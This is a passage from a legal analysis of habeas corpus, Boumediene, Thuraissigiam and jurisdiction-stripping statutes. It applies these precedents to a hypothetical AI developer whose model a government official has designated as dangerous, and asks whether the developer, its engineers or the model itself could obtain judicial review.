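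Roberts argued that the D.C. Circuit could send a case back to a new CSRT to consider new evidence, as appeals courts often send cases back to trial courts. The 2005 Act also required the Pentagon to provide for periodic review of new evidence. If the Deputy Secretary refused to convene a panel, Roberts thought, the detainee could challenge the refusal in the D.C. Circuit, because that court could enforce the procedures for new evidence. The majority relied heavily on a different reading of the same provisions, under which a refusal was not a "final decision" of a CSRT and so the D.C. Circuit could not review it.

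Roberts found the majority's last step the least fair. Kennedy had said that reading the missing powers into the Act would defeat Congress's purpose. Roberts called this a "Catch-22" because he took it to mean that the Court would accept no reading that could save the law. He also predicted that trial judges, facing the same secret evidence and distant witnesses, would end up with a system much like the one the Court had just rejected.

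In a separate dissent that the same four justices supported, Justice Scalia read *Eisentrager* as holding that foreigners held outside sovereign US territory have no constitutional right to habeas. He said the opinion's remarks about shipping and guards supported that rule without limiting it. The detainees' lawyers had found no case in Anglo-American history in which a court sent the writ to foreign soil. Scalia argued that such a decision would surely have been reported, while a refusal might well have gone unrecorded. He also thought it odd that the Constitution would allow suspension only for rebellion or invasion, which happen at home, if the writ also applied abroad, where the need to suspend it might be greater.

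Scalia thought that if the history was as unclear as the majority said, the Court had to uphold the statute, because judges owe Congress the benefit of the doubt, above all in military matters. This is probably his best point. Kennedy resolved the uncertainty with a general principle about the separation of powers, and Scalia answered that the Constitution contains no such free-standing principle, only particular clauses with particular meanings. The majority's best reply is the practical point that a limit on the executive does little if the executive can avoid it by choosing where to put the prison. The Bush administration's lawyers had advised in 2001 that courts probably lacked jurisdiction over Guantanamo.

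Scalia also predicted that the decision "will almost certainly cause more Americans to be killed". He cited at least 30 men who had returned to the fight after leaving Guantanamo. The executive had released those men without any court ordering it to. Their return is evidence that it is hard to tell who is dangerous, for judges as well as the military, but it does not show that judges would do worse.

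Some legal scholars criticize all nine justices. Congress had used its power to make exceptions to the Supreme Court's appellate jurisdiction, and Kennedy agreed that the words of section 7 covered the case. These scholars argue that the Court should have stopped there and left the meaning of the Suspension Clause to Congress and the President. The majority never identified the source of its power to go further, and the dissenters did not ask it to.

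Kennedy's opinion explains, though not in one place, how the Court could strike down a law that removed courts' jurisdiction. A court can always decide whether such a law is valid. If it is invalid, the older habeas statute, 28 U.S.C. § 2241, still applies and gives the court jurisdiction. The position of the Suspension Clause also matters, because it appears in a list of things Congress may not do. At Virginia's ratifying convention, Edmund Randolph described the clause as an "exception" to Congress's power to regulate the courts. It would mean very little if Congress could get around it by calling a suspension a rule about jurisdiction.

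That answer works because the Constitution mentions habeas by name. It names no right to judicial review of an agency's finding about a product, so *Boumediene* helps a company such as Developer D less than its result suggests. Justice Souter came closest to stating the theory openly. In a short concurrence, he wrote that Congress had removed the statutory route, so there had to be "constitutionally based jurisdiction or none at all".

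### What happened when the courts opened

Eight days after *Boumediene*, the D.C. Circuit issued its first decision on the merits of a detainee's case under the 2005 Act, and the detainee won. Huzaifa Parhat was a Uyghur, a member of a mostly Muslim minority in western China. A CSRT had classed him as an enemy combatant on the grounds that he was affiliated with a Uyghur group that was associated with al-Qaeda or the Taliban and had fought the United States or its partners. In *Parhat v. Gates*, the judges accepted for the sake of argument that he was linked to the group, then looked for evidence of the group's own links and fighting. The intelligence documents repeatedly used words such as "reportedly" and "said to" without giving a source. The government replied that several documents made the same claims. Judge Merrick Garland rejected that argument, comparing it to a Lewis Carroll character's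 belief that anything he says three times is true.

The D.C. Circuit ordered the government to release Parhat, transfer him or promptly hold a new CSRT. It also told him that he could seek release through habeas immediately. The decision gives Roberts some support, because the court had examined the evidence seriously under the statute that the Supreme Court had just called inadequate. But the order still allowed the Pentagon to try again with another panel, and Parhat had not relied on any new evidence. The statute's limits on new evidence were what had troubled Kennedy most.

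The courts never tested the 2005 Act's review process again. Kennedy had said that the Act remained intact, but in January 2009 the D.C. Circuit held in *Bismullah v. Gates* that its power to review detentions under the Act could not survive alongside habeas. The judges reasoned that Congress had created that review to replace habeas and would not have wanted detainees to have both. They dismissed the remaining petitions, and all challenges to detention then went to the trial judges in Washington.

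Those judges moved quickly at first. In November 2008 Judge Richard Leon, who had dismissed seven detainees' petitions in 2005, heard the cases of Lakhdar Boumediene, Nechla and four others whom the United States had taken from Bosnia. The government said the six men had planned to travel to Afghanistan to fight. Its evidence for this came from one unnamed source, and Leon did not have enough information to judge whether the source was reliable. He ordered the release of five of the six. Nechla returned to Bosnia the next month, and Boumediene went to France in May 2009.

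Detainees who won in court were not always released. The government conceded that Parhat and 16 other Uyghurs were not enemy combatants, but it could not safely return them to China. A trial judge ordered their release into the United States in October 2008. The D.C. Circuit reversed that order in February 2009, holding that courts could not force the government to admit them. Parhat left for Bermuda in June 2009, about a year after his victory.

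Elsea and Garcia counted 32 wins and nine losses for detainees as of January 2010, and these 17 men were among the wins. Without them, detainees had won 15 of 24 cases. Mark Denbeaux and colleagues at Seton Hall's law school later found that detainees won 59 per cent of the first 34 contested cases but, from July 2010, only one of the next 12.

Things changed in July 2010, when the D.C. Circuit decided *Al-Adahi v. Obama*. A trial judge had ordered the release of a Yemeni, Mohammed al-Adahi, after finding that no single piece of evidence proved he belonged to al-Qaeda. Judge Randolph, who had also written the 2007 ruling that *Boumediene* reversed, held that this reasoning was mistaken because facts that prove little separately can prove a lot together. As a hypothetical example, suppose that staying at a certain guest house is five times as common among al-Qaeda recruits as among other travellers,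 and that the same is true of leaving by a certain route. If the two facts are independent, doing both is 25 times as common among recruits as among other travellers.

The arithmetic is right, and a judge who rejects each fact in turn will miss it. But it works only if the facts are true and come from independent sources. Three reports that repeat one bad informant should count about as much as one report, which was Garland's point in *Parhat*. Earlier that year, *Al-Bihani v. Obama* had confirmed that judges must admit the government's hearsay and may uphold a detention on a preponderance of the evidence. After the two rulings, the government could build a case from many small pieces of second-hand evidence, and trial judges had less freedom to set the weak ones aside.

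The fall in the success rate probably overstates the effect of these rulings. Twelve cases is a small sample, and the government had reason to concede or settle its weakest cases early, so its later cases may have been stronger. Even so, the one detainee who won after July 2010 lost on appeal, for reasons that suggest the legal standard mattered a good deal.

Adnan Latif was a Yemeni whom Pakistani forces seized near the Afghan border in late 2001. He said he had travelled to get treatment for an old head injury. The government relied mainly on a report of an early interrogation, in which he had supposedly described being recruited and sent to fight with the Taliban. The trial judge found the report too unreliable to justify holding him. In *Latif v. Obama* (2011), the D.C. Circuit overturned that decision by two votes to one. It held that judges must presume that such a report accurately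 records what the prisoner said, unless he can show otherwise. The presumption did not extend to whether the statements were true, but that limit did little to help Latif, who denied making them.

Judge David Tatel dissented. Courts usually trust official records because clerks make them by a well-understood routine, and he saw no such routine behind an interrogation report produced in the confusion of war. He thought the majority had left little of *Boumediene*'s promise of meaningful review. Judge Janice Rogers Brown, who wrote for the majority, criticized the Supreme Court's "airy suppositions", which she said had caused great difficulty for judges and officials. The Supreme Court declined to hear Latif's appeal in June 2012. He died at Guantanamo that September, years after officials had approved him for transfer. The military ruled his death a suicide.

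By then the CSRT's presumption that the government's evidence was "genuine and accurate" was close to one the habeas courts applied, more or less as Roberts had predicted. But detainees now had lawyers who could read classified files, a judge outside the Pentagon and the right to bring new evidence, and they lost none of these in 2010.

The number of men who owe their freedom to the decision is harder to determine. The military had held nearly 780 people at Guantanamo, and about 270 were still there in June 2008, so some 500 had left without a court order. Many later departures resulted from diplomacy and the executive's own reviews. The decision's clearest effect was in the contested cases from late 2008 to mid-2010, when judges reviewed the evidence against men whom CSRTs had confirmed as enemy combatants and more often than not found it insufficient. Five of the six men from Bosnia won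 release orders after nearly seven years in detention because a judge examined the source of one claim against them.

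## Why habeas protects people in custody and not a company or a model

The detainees in *Boumediene* won because the government was holding them. The federal habeas statute lets a judge decide whether a person's custody violates the Constitution, a treaty or another federal law. Like most people with a grievance against the government, Developer D is not in custody, so it cannot use the statute.

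### What counts as custody

In the Seventh Circuit's *Waste Management of Wisconsin, Inc. v. Fokakis* (1980), Judge Harlington Wood noted that the Supreme Court had by then extended custody well beyond being locked in a cell. A prisoner on parole is in custody, and so is a convicted person released before the sentence starts on a promise to return. A prisoner who files while locked up can continue the case after release. But Wood added that all these situations still have some link to physical restraint.

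In that case, a Wisconsin court had convicted the company Waste Management under the state's antitrust law and fined it $4,000, and the company wanted a federal court to declare the conviction unconstitutional. It sued under a general civil rights statute because, as both sides agreed, a corporation can never be in custody and so can never get habeas. The company argued that Congress must therefore have meant to give corporations another way into federal court.

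Wood disagreed. He reasoned that freedom from imprisonment is one of the benefits of being a corporation, like the rule that shareholders do not owe the company's debts. His court had recently refused to hear a habeas challenge from a man fined $150 for a weapons offence, because a fine is not custody. Allowing the company to seek habeas would have given it a right that the court had denied to a person with the same complaint.

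Both sides agreed on the custody point, so the court did not have to decide it, and the case is a weaker precedent than it looks. But a person who had suffered only what D has would lose too. Mark Woodard ran a business from his property, and the City of Beloit, Wisconsin, alleged that this broke its zoning code. He petitioned for habeas twice in the spring of 2005. The federal court for the Western District of Wisconsin dismissed the first petition because the dispute was civil and did not restrain his liberty, and in *In re Woodard* (2005) it found the second no different. In *Ammiyhuwd v. Pompeo*, a man whom officials had refused a diplomatic passport claimed that the refusal put him in "Federal custody and slavery". He lost for the same reason. Neither petitioner had a strong case, but even an excellent argument about zoning or passports would not have entitled them to use habeas.

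A ban on selling a model is closer to Woodard's zoning dispute than to the detentions at Guantanamo. The company's staff remain free, and the model, a very large file of numbers, stays on D's computers, where D can still study it. Even if federal agents took the computers, they would be seizing property, and the law has separate remedies for that.

### The Supreme Court's narrower account of the writ

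Congress has already barred courts from reviewing one kind of executive finding about individuals, and in *Department of Homeland Security v. Thuraissigiam* (2020) the Supreme Court upheld the bar as it applied to the man who challenged it.

Vijayakumar Thuraissigiam, a Tamil from Sri Lanka, crossed the southern border in January 2017, and a Border Patrol agent stopped him within 25 yards. The government put him into expedited removal, a fast deportation process. To get a full asylum hearing, he had to show a "credible fear of persecution", which means a significant possibility of qualifying for asylum. He said a group of men had abducted and beaten him, but he did not know who they were or why. An asylum officer, a supervisor and an immigration judge all ruled against him.

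Congress had barred courts from reviewing that ruling. A habeas judge could check only whether the petitioner was a foreigner, whether the government had ordered the removal, and whether the petitioner already had permanent residence, refugee status or asylum.

Justice Samuel Alito, writing for five justices, held that this did not violate the Suspension Clause. He described the writ as no more than a way of "contesting the lawfulness of restraint and securing release". Thuraissigiam's petition never mentioned release. He wanted another chance to apply for asylum, and he did not dispute that the government could lawfully hold him in the meantime. Alito noted that the government was willing to release him, but only onto a plane to Sri Lanka.

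Thuraissigiam's supporters searched for cases from around 1789 to show how flexible the writ used to be. English judges had heard petitions from a doctor held for malpractice, a man held for not paying a sewer charge, a young woman bound to an apprenticeship and a wife confined by her estranged husband. Some of these disputes were about money or professional conduct, much like a modern regulator's, but in each one somebody was holding a person whom the court could order released. The list is the best historical evidence that habeas is limited to people in custody, because the people who compiled it were trying to show how far habeas could stretch.

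Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Kagan, dissented. She read the petition as an ordinary request to be free of wrongful custody and noted that the Court had never treated release as the only remedy a habeas judge can order. She also thought it unfair to demand a matching case from before 1789, when England had nothing like modern immigration controls.

In *Thuraissigiam and the Future of the Suspension Clause* (2020), Amanda Tyler, who has written a history of habeas in wartime, partly agreed with each side. She accepted that the classic remedy was release. But the Court had ordered further hearings instead in both *Hamdi* and *Boumediene*, so she doubted how much of *Boumediene* would survive *Thuraissigiam*'s approach. She also noted that Alito used 1789 as his benchmark because of a footnote in Thuraissigiam's own brief, which should leave later petitioners free to argue that the writ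 has expanded since then.

Just Security's *The Supreme Court's Attack on Habeas Corpus in DHS v. Thuraissigiam* warned that the ruling endangered everyone, including US citizens, by reopening settled questions. A post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, said the decision accurately stated the Court's current position, now that Justice Kavanaugh had replaced Justice Kennedy. But the post also conceded that Justice Sotomayor was probably right to accuse Justice Alito of ignoring *Boumediene*, so the two assessments conflict less than they seem to.

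Neither account helps a company. The justices disagreed about what a judge may do for a person the government is holding, and even Sotomayor's broader reading of the writ presupposes executive detention.

In a footnote, Alito acknowledged that if Congress could stop courts from hearing any claim at all, the government might abuse people in ways unrelated to detention. Lawyers would then "no doubt" argue that other parts of the Constitution guaranteed judicial review. The Court left that question open because it had no reason to decide it.

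### The half of section 7 that survived

After *Boumediene* struck down the habeas paragraph of section 7, lawyers for former detainees argued that paragraph (e)(2), which barred detainees' lawsuits other than habeas petitions, was invalid too. Every appeals court that ruled on the question in the following years rejected that argument, which is the clearest evidence that the Suspension Clause protects only challenges to custody.

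Yasser al-Zahrani and Salah al-Salami died at Guantanamo on 10 June 2006. A Navy investigation concluded that they had hanged themselves, which their families disputed. Their fathers sued the United States and its officials for damages, alleging torture, arbitrary detention and wrongful death. The trial judge dismissed the case without relying on the review bar. In *Al-Zahrani v. Rodriguez* (2012), Chief Judge David Sentelle of the D.C. Circuit held that the bar, paragraph (e)(2), required dismissal. He reasoned that this paragraph had no effect on habeas, so the Suspension Clause was "not relevant" to it. He presumed that the Supreme Court had used "a scalpel and not a bludgeon" on section 7, striking down only the part that barred habeas.

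The fathers also argued that Congress could not leave them without a remedy for a constitutional violation. Sentelle answered that they sought only money damages, which the Constitution does not guarantee. He relied on a case in which the Supreme Court refused to let a serviceman sue for damages after the military secretly gave him LSD, even though he may have had no other effective remedy. In *The Subtle New (Constitutional) Holding in Al-Zahrani* (2012), the law professor Steve Vladeck found the result unsurprising but the opinion "fairly cryptic".

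The Ninth Circuit gave fuller reasoning in *Hamad v. Gates* (2013). Pakistani forces seized Adel Hamad, a Sudanese man, in 2002, and he spent years at Guantanamo. A CSRT confirmed him as an enemy combatant in March 2005. That November a review board decided he could go home, but he did not leave until December 2007. He sued former Defense Secretary Robert Gates and other officials for damages.

Judge Sandra Ikuta first rejected Hamad's claim that the Supreme Court had struck down the whole of section 7. The Court had objected only to the loss of habeas, which (e)(2) does not take away. Hamad also argued that if one of the two paragraphs was invalid, the other was too. When part of a statute is unconstitutional, a court keeps the rest if it is valid, can work alone and still serves Congress's basic aims. Ikuta found that (e)(2) could work alone because it covers a separate set of lawsuits.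 It also served Congress's aims, since Congress had repeatedly tried to limit detainees' suits of every kind.

Hamad's last argument matters most to a company. He said that Congress had closed every federal court to his constitutional claim, and that the Supreme Court had never approved such a law. Ikuta agreed that the Supreme Court had always avoided the question, but she avoided it too, because Hamad, like the fathers in *Al-Zahrani*, sought only damages. The Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal.

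The South Carolina Law Review's *Amuer v. Gates* (2014) reports that the Fourth Circuit reached the same conclusion about (e)(2) in another former detainee's case. In *Al-Nashiri v. MacDonald*, the Ninth Circuit also applied (e)(2) to a suit seeking a declaration rather than damages. A prisoner facing a military commission argued that it could not try him for events in Yemen because the United States had not been at war there. He could still make that argument to the commission and on appeal from it, so the ruling did not shut him out of court entirely.

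In two other cases, the enemy-combatant label barred former detainees from suing even after their release. A trial judge granted habeas to Abdul Rahim al-Janko in 2009, and the government released him that October. When he sued over his detention, the D.C. Circuit held in *Al Janko v. Gates* (2014) that section 7 barred the suit because a CSRT had once found him to be an enemy combatant, even though a court had since decided that the government had no right to hold him. The D.C. Circuit later applied the same rule to another former detainee in *Jawad v. Gates*. If Congress barred review whenever the government designated an AI developer as dangerous, the same reading would block lawsuits even after a court had found the designation mistaken.

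These cases do not settle what would happen to D. The plaintiffs were foreigners whom the military had held abroad and who sought damages. When Ikuta rejected Hamad's complaint of unequal treatment, she relied on Congress's broad latitude over war, foreign relations and the treatment of non-citizens. D is an American company that wants a judge to lift its designation.

### What the fall of the habeas half opened

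People still in custody did better in court than the former detainees. In 2013 three Guantanamo prisoners, Ahmed Belbacha, Abu Dhiab and Shaker Aamer, joined a hunger strike while the government was still holding them despite having cleared them for release. Medical staff strapped hunger strikers into a restraint chair and fed them through a tube in the nose, and the three asked for a court order against this force-feeding. Two trial judges concluded that (e)(2) barred the request because it concerned the conditions of confinement.

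In *Aamer v. Obama* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that Guantanamo prisoners could use habeas to challenge their force-feeding. Judge David Tatel explained that the ordinary habeas statute applied in full at Guantanamo after *Boumediene*, and that the circuit's older decisions let prisoners use habeas to attack the form of their detention as well as the fact of it. Because the force-feeding claims were habeas claims, § 2241(e)(2) did not bar them. The government objected that Congress had plainly meant to keep such cases out of court. Tatel accepted this, but said judges cannot enforce "a non-existent statute", and Congress had not replaced the paragraph that the Supreme Court struck down. The prisoners still lost because they had not shown that they were entitled to an immediate order. Judge Stephen Williams dissented on jurisdiction.

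Tatel did not decide whether the Constitution protects claims about prison conditions, and after *Thuraissigiam* a court might say it does not. The case still shows a risk for anyone drafting a review bar. When the Supreme Court struck down the habeas paragraph, it restored the entire habeas statute, which may have covered more than the Constitution requires.

### When a label leads to detention

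Habeas could still matter in a dispute over AI. If D's engineers kept the designated model running for a hospital that depends on it, and prosecutors had one of them jailed, that engineer could seek habeas. Because the engineer would be in custody on US soil, the court would not need *Boumediene*'s analysis of overseas territory. Judges normally expect defendants to raise their objections at the criminal trial first, so habeas would matter most if the government detained someone without charge or tried to deport them.

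In 2025 the Supreme Court decided two cases about detention under the Alien Enemies Act of 1798, which lets the President detain and remove citizens of a hostile nation during a declared war, an invasion or a "predatory incursion". In March 2025 President Trump invoked the Act against Venezuelans whom the government labelled members of Tren de Aragua, a criminal gang, and officials flew more than 100 men to a prison in El Salvador. Several detainees sued in Washington under the Administrative Procedure Act.

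In *Trump v. J.G.G.* (April 2025), the Court ruled five to four that the detainees had sued in the wrong way and in the wrong place. Because they were challenging their confinement and removal, they had to file habeas petitions in the Texas district where the government was holding them. But the justices also agreed that detainees must get notice early enough to file a petition before removal. A judge could then decide what the Alien Enemies Act means, whether it is constitutional, and whether the particular person is in fact an "alien enemy".

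The government gave Venezuelans at another Texas detention centre about 24 hours' notice of removal, with no information on how to contest it. In *A.A.R.P. v. Trump* (May 2025), the Court held by seven votes to two that this was not enough, and it blocked their removal under the Act while the case continued. It did not decide whether the President had invoked the Act lawfully. In September a panel of the Fifth Circuit held that he had not, because there was no invasion or predatory incursion. The full Fifth Circuit set aside that ruling later that month by agreeing to rehear the case.

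The notice rule matters because habeas depends on custody. Tyler recalls a hypothetical in which the government deports a foreign resident before the person can reach a court. Once abroad and free, that person may have a good legal claim but can't bring it in a habeas petition, because they are no longer in custody.

Suppose the government designates D itself, decides that the Chinese-born researchers on its staff are a security risk, and detains one of them for deportation. A researcher who already lives in the United States can use habeas to contest that detention, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Thuraissigiam*. A researcher who is still abroad and cannot get a visa has no custody to challenge. A researcher stopped at the border on a first attempt to enter could petition for release, but a judge would be unlikely to review the decision to keep them out.

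Even for a permanent resident, a statute can leave habeas formally in place and still postpone review of the government's finding until long after detention begins. In March 2025 immigration officers arrested Mahmoud Khalil, a permanent resident and recent graduate student at Columbia University, after Secretary of State Marco Rubio determined that his presence harmed US foreign policy. A federal judge in New Jersey ordered his release after more than three months. In January 2026 a Third Circuit panel held 2–1 that the judge had lacked jurisdiction, because immigration law required Khalil to bring his claims later, in an appeal from a final removal order.

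### Could an AI system be the petitioner?

Someone might seek habeas for an AI model rather than its developer, since the designation is about the model. The only nonhuman petitioners state courts have considered are animals. In 2022 New York's highest court, by five votes to two, refused habeas to Happy, an elephant at the Bronx Zoo. The majority held that the writ protects the liberty of human beings, and added that moving Happy to a sanctuary, as the group acting for her wanted, would not have been a release. Judge Rowan Wilson, dissenting, answered that courts had once used the writ for people with few legal rights of their own, such as enslaved people. In January 2025 the Colorado Supreme Court unanimously rejected a similar petition for five elephants at a Colorado Springs zoo, because an elephant is not a person under the state's habeas statute.

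Neither decision binds a federal court, but a model would have a harder case to make than an elephant. Happy had one body, which the zoo kept in one place, whereas a model may exist as many identical copies on different computers. The only meaningful "release" for a model would be deployment, which the designation forbids. A judge could not order deployment without first deciding that the designation was unlawful, and a judge has no reason under habeas to reach that question unless a person is in custody.

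### The result for Developer D

D cannot file a habeas petition, because a company cannot be held in custody, and losing the right to sell a product is not custody even for a human being. Its chief executive cannot file one either, because the company's financial losses do not put the executive in custody. *Boumediene* therefore gives D no direct help against the review bar.

An engineer jailed for running the model would be in a stronger position than D. The bar does not mention habeas, so under the clear-statement rule a court could probably hear the engineer's petition without striking the bar down. If the judge found the designation unlawful, D could cite that ruling in other proceedings. But the order would free only the engineer, and the ban on the model would remain in force. D would also need an employee to risk prison to get the ruling. To get its own review of the designation, D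 needs a constitutional right that does not depend on custody.

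## Whether Congress can bar constitutional claims by a company

The Due Process Clause protects any "person", in custody or not, and courts count a corporation as a person for this purpose. In *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* (2026), the D.C. Circuit applied that rule to a Chinese maker of laser sensors that the Pentagon had listed as a military company. So Developer D can claim that the Secretary designated its model without fair procedure. If D believed that the Secretary was punishing it for its public statements, it could also rely on the First Amendment. The obstacle to both claims is the clause providing that "no court shall have jurisdiction to review" the Secretary's finding.

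Whether that clause stops D depends first on its wording. The clear-statement rule favours D because the clause does not mention constitutional claims. The question would be harder if Congress rewrote the clause to name constitutional claims and close every court to them. The Supreme Court has never ruled on such a law.

### The clear-statement rule

The Supreme Court developed the rule in *Johnson v. Robison* (1974). Robison was a conscientious objector who had worked for two years in a Boston hospital instead of serving in the military. He applied for veterans' educational benefits, and the Veterans' Administration turned him down because he had never been on active duty. He sued on behalf of everyone in his position, arguing that the benefits law violated religious freedom and equal protection.

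The government responded by invoking a bar on judicial review that had been part of veterans' law, in some form, since 1933. The Administrator's decisions "on any question of law or fact under any law" providing veterans' benefits were final, and no court had "power or jurisdiction" to review them. Justice William Brennan reasoned that an official decides a question "under" a statute by applying it to a particular person's facts. Robison agreed that the statute excluded him and challenged Congress's decision to write it that way. The agency's appeals board had said it had no authority over constitutional questions, so there was no agency decision on his claim for the bar to protect.

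Brennan also looked at why Congress wanted the bar. The agency had told a House subcommittee in 1952 that the bar saved the cost of lawsuits and kept technical decisions, such as disability ratings, uniform across the country. Congress tightened the wording in 1970, after the D.C. Circuit read it narrowly, but Brennan saw no sign that Congress was considering constitutional claims. The Court read the clause as not covering Robison's claim, because covering it would raise "serious questions" about whether the clause was valid. The Court then rejected the claim on the merits.

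D could use *Robison* to argue that the frontier-model law is unconstitutional because it attaches criminal penalties to a finding that nobody can contest. D would then be challenging a choice Congress made. But D also objects to the Secretary's decision under the statute in its own case, and for that it needs the Supreme Court's *Webster, Director of Central Intelligence v. Doe* (1988).

John Doe, as the court papers call him, joined the CIA in 1973 as a clerk-typist and by 1977 was a covert electronics technician. His superiors consistently rated him excellent or outstanding. In January 1982 he told a security officer that he was gay. The agency gave him a polygraph test that asked about foreign partners and leaked secrets, and the examiner told him he had passed. The Director still dismissed him. The agency said his homosexuality was a security threat but would not explain what the threat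 was.

The National Security Act of 1947 let the Director dismiss any employee "in his discretion" if he should "deem such termination necessary or advisable" for the good of the country. Chief Justice William Rehnquist, writing for the majority, separated Doe's claims under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) from his other claims. The APA claims failed because the statute required only that the Director deem the dismissal advisable, and a judge could hardly check that without cross-examining him about national security.

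The Court let Doe's constitutional claims proceed. Rehnquist held that Congress must make its intent clear if it wants to bar such claims, partly because a statute would raise a "serious constitutional question" if it kept someone with a colorable constitutional claim (one with enough substance to deserve a hearing) out of every court. A broad grant of discretion was not clear enough. The government objected that judges would be "rummaging around" in the CIA, but Rehnquist noted that courts already heard job-discrimination suits against the agency and that a trial judge could control how much secret material came out. Doe eventually lost when the D.C. Circuit rejected his remaining claims in 1993.

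Justice Antonin Scalia's dissent raised an objection that is hard to dismiss. He asked what the trial court had left to do if the judgement about the nation's interests really belonged to the Director alone. If the agency denied that it had dismissed Doe for being gay, the judge would have to find out what other reasons there might have been, which could mean examining whether he had failed on secret missions. A constitutional claim about motive would then lead the court to review the whole decision anyway. The same would happen if D alleged retaliation, because a judge could not tell a pretext from a real safety finding without looking at the evidence of danger.

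Scalia also denied that constitutional claims deserve special treatment. He wrote that someone whom the government has cheated out of $100,000 under a contract has more at stake than someone who says that a $100 licence fee violates equal protection. The first person does have more money at stake, but Congress creates most statutory rights and can repeal them, along with any right to sue over them. Congress did not create the right to due process, so there is a reason to require Congress to say so clearly before a court concludes that the right has become unenforceable.

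### The Oregon wind farms

The law in *Webster* gave an official wide discretion but did not mention courts. D's statute mentions them, as did the statute in the D.C. Circuit's *Ralls Corporation v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014), the closest precedent to D's situation.

Ralls is an American company whose two owners were Chinese nationals working for Sany, a Chinese manufacturing group. In March 2012 it bought four companies set up to build wind farms in Oregon. One site was inside a zone the Navy used for low-level flying and bombing practice, and the other three were within seven miles of it. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of senior officials chaired by the Treasury Secretary, can review a foreign purchase of an American business before or after it closes. Ralls notified CFIUS in June, after learning that the Pentagon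 would do so if Ralls did not. Ralls answered questions and gave a presentation, but it said nobody told it what the concern was.

CFIUS ordered Ralls to stop building and stay off the sites. On 28 September President Obama ordered Ralls to sell all four companies within 90 days. His order cited "credible evidence" that Ralls "might take action that threatens to impair the national security", but did not include any of it. The government later conceded that other foreign-owned turbines were operating near the same airspace.

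Under the Defense Production Act, the President's actions and findings in such a case "shall not be subject to judicial review". The trial judge held that this barred Ralls's claims that the President's order exceeded the statute and denied the company equal protection. She decided that she could hear the due process claim but dismissed it because, in her view, Ralls had bought the companies knowing that a President might veto the deal and had been able to put its side to CFIUS.

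On appeal, Ralls pressed the due process claim and dropped the other two against the President. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, writing for a unanimous panel, asked whether there was "clear and convincing" evidence that Congress had meant to bar a constitutional claim. The government argued that the President's "actions" included his choice not to give Ralls more notice. Henderson read the word more narrowly, concluding that Congress had protected from review only the final action prohibiting the purchase. The text did not mention constitutional claims about the procedure that came before it.

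Two older decisions supported her. *Ralpho v. Bell* (D.C. Cir. 1977) concerned a commission that compensated Micronesians for injuries in the Second World War. Congress had made the commission's awards "final and conclusive for all purposes" and not subject to review, but the court still heard a claim that the commission had relied on secret evidence. In *Ungar v. Smith* (1981), owners wanted back property that the United States had seized during the war. The court again heard the claim, although the statute ruled out review "by any court".

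The government's best precedent was *McBryde* (2001), in which the D.C. Circuit refused to hear a due process claim from a federal judge whom other judges had disciplined. Congress had sent cases like his to a committee of federal judges who could consider constitutional objections, so a lawsuit would have repeated their work. Ralls had no such committee. The government pointed to congressional oversight instead, but Henderson doubted that Congress, by asking for a yearly report on decisions already made, meant to take over the courts' job of checking whether the procedure was fair.

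In *Elgin v. Department of the Treasury* (2012), the Supreme Court held that the clear-statement rule does not apply when a statute merely sends constitutional claims to a particular court. Someone drafting a review bar therefore needs a clear statement to keep constitutional claims out of every court, but not to send them to one court.

The government also called the dispute a political question, one that the Constitution leaves to the President or Congress. Henderson agreed that judges could not decide whether the wind farms threatened national security. They probably could not have done so even without a review bar, since the D.C. Circuit had already declined to review the State Department's findings that foreign terrorist organisations threatened national security. But whether Ralls should have seen the evidence was an ordinary legal question.

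Ralls clearly won on the merits. It had owned the companies under Oregon law from the day the sale closed, and the government could not weaken that ownership by announcing in advance that it might intervene. The President had taken property worth about $6 million without telling Ralls why. The court held that Ralls was entitled to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it, but not to see classified evidence, learn the President's thinking or get a ruling on whether he was right. The court sent the case back without cancelling his order. The two sides settled in 2015, so no judge decided whether the turbines were dangerous.

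If a judge followed *Ralls*, D could challenge the secrecy of the evidence in court. The bar on review in D's case is worded more narrowly than the one in *Ralls*, since it covers only the Secretary's "finding". But D would win only a chance to persuade the Secretary. Its engineers could read the unclassified test results and explain what was wrong with them, and the Secretary could read their reply and designate the model again. The judge would check only that this exchange had taken place.

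A retaliation claim is less certain than a procedural one. *Webster* supports it, because Doe's claims went beyond procedure to equal protection and privacy. But the trial judge in *Ralls* treated the equal protection claim as a forbidden attack on the merits. Ralls did not appeal that point, so the D.C. Circuit did not rule on it. Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Pentagon's Anthropic Designation Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System*, argued three days after the Pentagon's announcement that *Webster* would let Anthropic bring both kinds of claim despite the Pentagon's review bar. That seems the better reading of *Webster*, though the procedural claim has more precedent behind it.

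### If Congress names constitutional claims

Suppose D wins and Congress responds as it did after *Hamdan*. It amends the law so that no federal or state court may hear "any claim, including a claim under the Constitution", arising from a designation. A court could no longer use the clear-statement rule and would have to decide whether the Constitution allows such a law.

Defenders of Congress's power to limit court review usually start with *Ex parte McCardle* (1869). The army was holding William McCardle, a Mississippi newspaper editor, for articles attacking the military government that Congress imposed on the South after the Civil War. He sought habeas, lost, and appealed to the Supreme Court under an 1867 statute. After the justices heard argument, Congress repealed the part of the statute that allowed the appeal, plainly to stop them from ruling on its policy. The Court dismissed the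 case, saying that it could not inquire into Congress's motives and could do nothing else without jurisdiction.

The Court added in *McCardle* that the repeal did not affect its other powers to review habeas cases, and later in 1869 it used one of them to take up another Mississippi prisoner's case, *Ex parte Yerger*. *McCardle* therefore shows that Congress may take away a particular appeal for a bad reason, but not that it may leave a person with no court at all.

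Scalia's dissent in *Webster* is the fullest judicial argument that Congress can go further. He began by noting that lower federal courts have only the jurisdiction Congress gives them, as the Supreme Court had held in *Sheldon v. Sill* (1850). He argued that if the Constitution guarantees any court for a constitutional claim, it guarantees at most a state court, with an appeal to the Supreme Court.

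Justice Scalia then denied that every constitutional claim must have a court to hear it. He pointed out that the Constitution makes each house of Congress the judge of its own members' elections, so a candidate with a serious claim that his opponent stole the seat cannot take it to court. Judges also refuse to decide political questions, and they can refuse an injunction that would harm the public. Scalia said nobody thinks a court could make the President keep a Secretary of State whom he had dismissed for his religion. He then asked whether the same holds for the deputy or the head of the European desk. Somebody has to decide which jobs are unreviewable, and he saw no reason why Congress could not do it, at least within broad limits. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor reached a similar result on narrower grounds. She had no doubt that Congress could close the lower federal courts to a dismissed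 CIA employee, whatever the general rule, because control over secrets belongs mainly to the President.

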